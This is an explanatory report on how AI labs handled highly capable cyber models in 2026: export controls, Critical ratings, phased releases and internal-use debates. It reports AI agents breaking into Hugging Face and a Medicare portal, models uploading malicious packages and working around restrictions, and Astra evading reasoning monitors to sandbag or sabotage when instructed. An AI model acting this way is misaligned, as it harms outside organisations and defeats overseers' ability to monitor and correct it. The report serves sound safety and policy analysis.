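Anthropic then tried giving the public and experts different levels of access. Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute in New York. Fable has extra checks for hacking and biological misuse, which later complicated its prompt injection scores. Some customers complained that Fable refused too many legitimate requests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic released updated versions of both models in September to address this and other complaints, while both it and OpenAI were preparing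 to sell shares to the public.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department, citing security, used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center describes the order as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Both models returned on 1 July, according to an October article in Lawfare, a national security law publication. OpenAI faced similar pressure over GPT-5.6. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that only a limited number of government-vetted organisations would get the model at first.

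A government, unlike a single company, can hold back competing models at the same time, which reduces the competitive disadvantage of waiting. But the administration decided each case separately, and Saif Khan, a technology adviser to the previous administration, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. He considered the restrictions an overreaction to predictable concerns and blamed the lack of preparation on officials who had dismissed the risks.

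In early August the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for advanced models but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, and Lawfare reached a similar conclusion. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell what Anthropic had to show to get its models back, or whether the models became any safer during those 19 days.

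### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI had to apply its own promise to GPT-6 Astra that summer. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was already training it. The main decisions came quickly:

- After the July incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its research systems.
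- On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements.
- On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that its largest planned training run was still on hold.
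- On 28 August it restarted a large run that it had paused.
- On 1 September it rated Astra Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.
- On 3 September it released Astra.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the rating. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to take full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

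OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first announcing that the model might be Critical. During that time the company did hold back real work, to its own detriment. Yet in its 2025 framework OpenAI had predicted a further update before any model reached this level, and on 18 August it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The September announcement says the safeguards must stop criminals from using Astra for advanced attacks, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. It doesn't give a measurable standard for either task, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards were sufficient.

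One of its tests shows that that judgement is far from a guarantee. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got past Astra's own training. OpenAI has further defences, including classifiers that look for misuse and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts. The attacker here is a customer, so the company can notice failed attempts and close the account, whereas a stranger who emails an inbox assistant risks little by trying again.

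OpenAI at first withheld some of Astra's abilities instead of the whole model. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses would get the model first and compared this rollout to the restricted release of Mythos. Only a small group of testers could initially use Astra for advanced security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded this limit would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their systems.

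### Twelve break-ins in twelve attempts

By December the AI Security Institute had built a much harder simulated company network, called Zero Energy. In earlier test networks, the designers had planted a route for an attacker to find. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route, so a model must find one the designers missed.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the number of runs:

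| Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed, with a twelfth stopped by an unrelated fault |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. At that price, a criminal could attack many companies even if most attempts failed.

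The result is weaker evidence about real companies. No security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and all 12 runs attacked the same network. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also states that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do. Even so, the improvement was fast. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that a model first completed the much easier network only in April. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

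The Institute thought its results supported the Critical rating OpenAI had given both Astra models. Under the framework, that rating required OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards while it developed GPT-6.2 Astra and before it released the model, but didn't require it to withhold the model. The framework also lets the company reuse safeguards from an earlier model if they cover the same risks. Because the Institute tested the model without safeguards, its results confirm that OpenAI needed strong ones but can't show whether it had them.

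OpenAI's monitoring might catch an attack as slow as these. In its research systems, the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something suspicious. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they should pause the activity. If the monitors noticed the attack early, the pause would come with more than four hours left in even the quickest Zero Energy run. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing as the activity it watches.

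### Damage with no attacker

The Hugging Face break-in was one of several incidents in which a model attacked real systems without a criminal asking it to. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to the magazine Information Age. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

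That summer the AI Security Institute, which tests models for such behaviour, also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during its own cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) attributes most of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

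Anthropic searched 481 million records of its models' activity and found four incidents involving them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, an outside partner had built tests in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and an unreleased research model attacked other organisations' systems.

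These four incidents are weak evidence of disobedience, because the models had reason to think their targets were simulated. Correct test settings would have prevented the harm. But the incidents show that a capable model can end up attacking a stranger when its testers make an ordinary mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, built after the incidents, that blocks a model when it tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access.

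A later set of incidents is harder to blame on the setup. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies had already paused some evaluations in the summer while they added controls.

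Suspending a model's internet access is a narrower form of waiting than withholding the whole model. It addresses the danger directly, because a model with no route to the internet can't attack a government website, whether by mistake or against instructions. But isolation depends on the software that enforces it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

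OpenAI also tried to train the behaviour away. It built a test from the hardest tasks its agents had faced before the Hugging Face break-in and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is good evidence that training reduced a known kind of misbehaviour, but weaker evidence about kinds the testers haven't thought of.

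Such behaviour may also be getting harder to see. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over this reasoning than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI has evidence only that Astra can do this when told to. But a company that relies on monitoring to justify a release has reason to worry when its newest model is harder to monitor than the last.

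### Models that stay inside

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported on a dispute inside both companies in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen people familiar with the dispute described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that these models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

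Most of Mills's sources were anonymous, and the account does not give enough detail for outsiders to check what happened in the internal tests. The companies' published reports support parts of it, including the break-ins and the decline in monitoring. Some employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

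The employees and others were also debating a compromise in which the companies would use their strongest models internally but stop releasing them to the public. Outsiders might still benefit from finished products, for instance in science or mathematics. This would prevent a good deal of misuse, since criminals couldn't subscribe to the models. But only a few companies would then have the most powerful systems, and defenders elsewhere would have to do without them.

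Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company argued that its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. It added that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security.

The incidents of 2026 support the first part of that reply. Unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mills, and one of Anthropic's research models attacked outside systems before any customer could use it. An internal model may also have more access than a public one, because staff let it work on the company's own code and computers. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for programming and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger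 "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions and had no plans to release it, so it was not withheld for security, but it shows that a model can get heavy use inside a company without being released.

Even if the reply is right, releasing a model adds the risk of misuse to whatever danger it already poses inside the company, and lets it act unexpectedly in many more places. People worried about misuse can reasonably ask a company to withhold a model from the public, but those worried about the model's own conduct have to ask for more, such as tighter limits on internal use or a halt to training until the controls improve.

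The companies disagreed about whether they had reached that point. In August, while OpenAI was slowing work on Astra, Anthropic published a 186-page report saying that no pause on its most capable models was required if it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By November, OpenAI wanted limits that would apply to all developers. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before their models passed each agreed threshold, starting with a check on how well people can monitor the model. A company that waited would then lose less ground to its rivals. OpenAI has not yet said where the first threshold should be or what a developer must do to pass the check.
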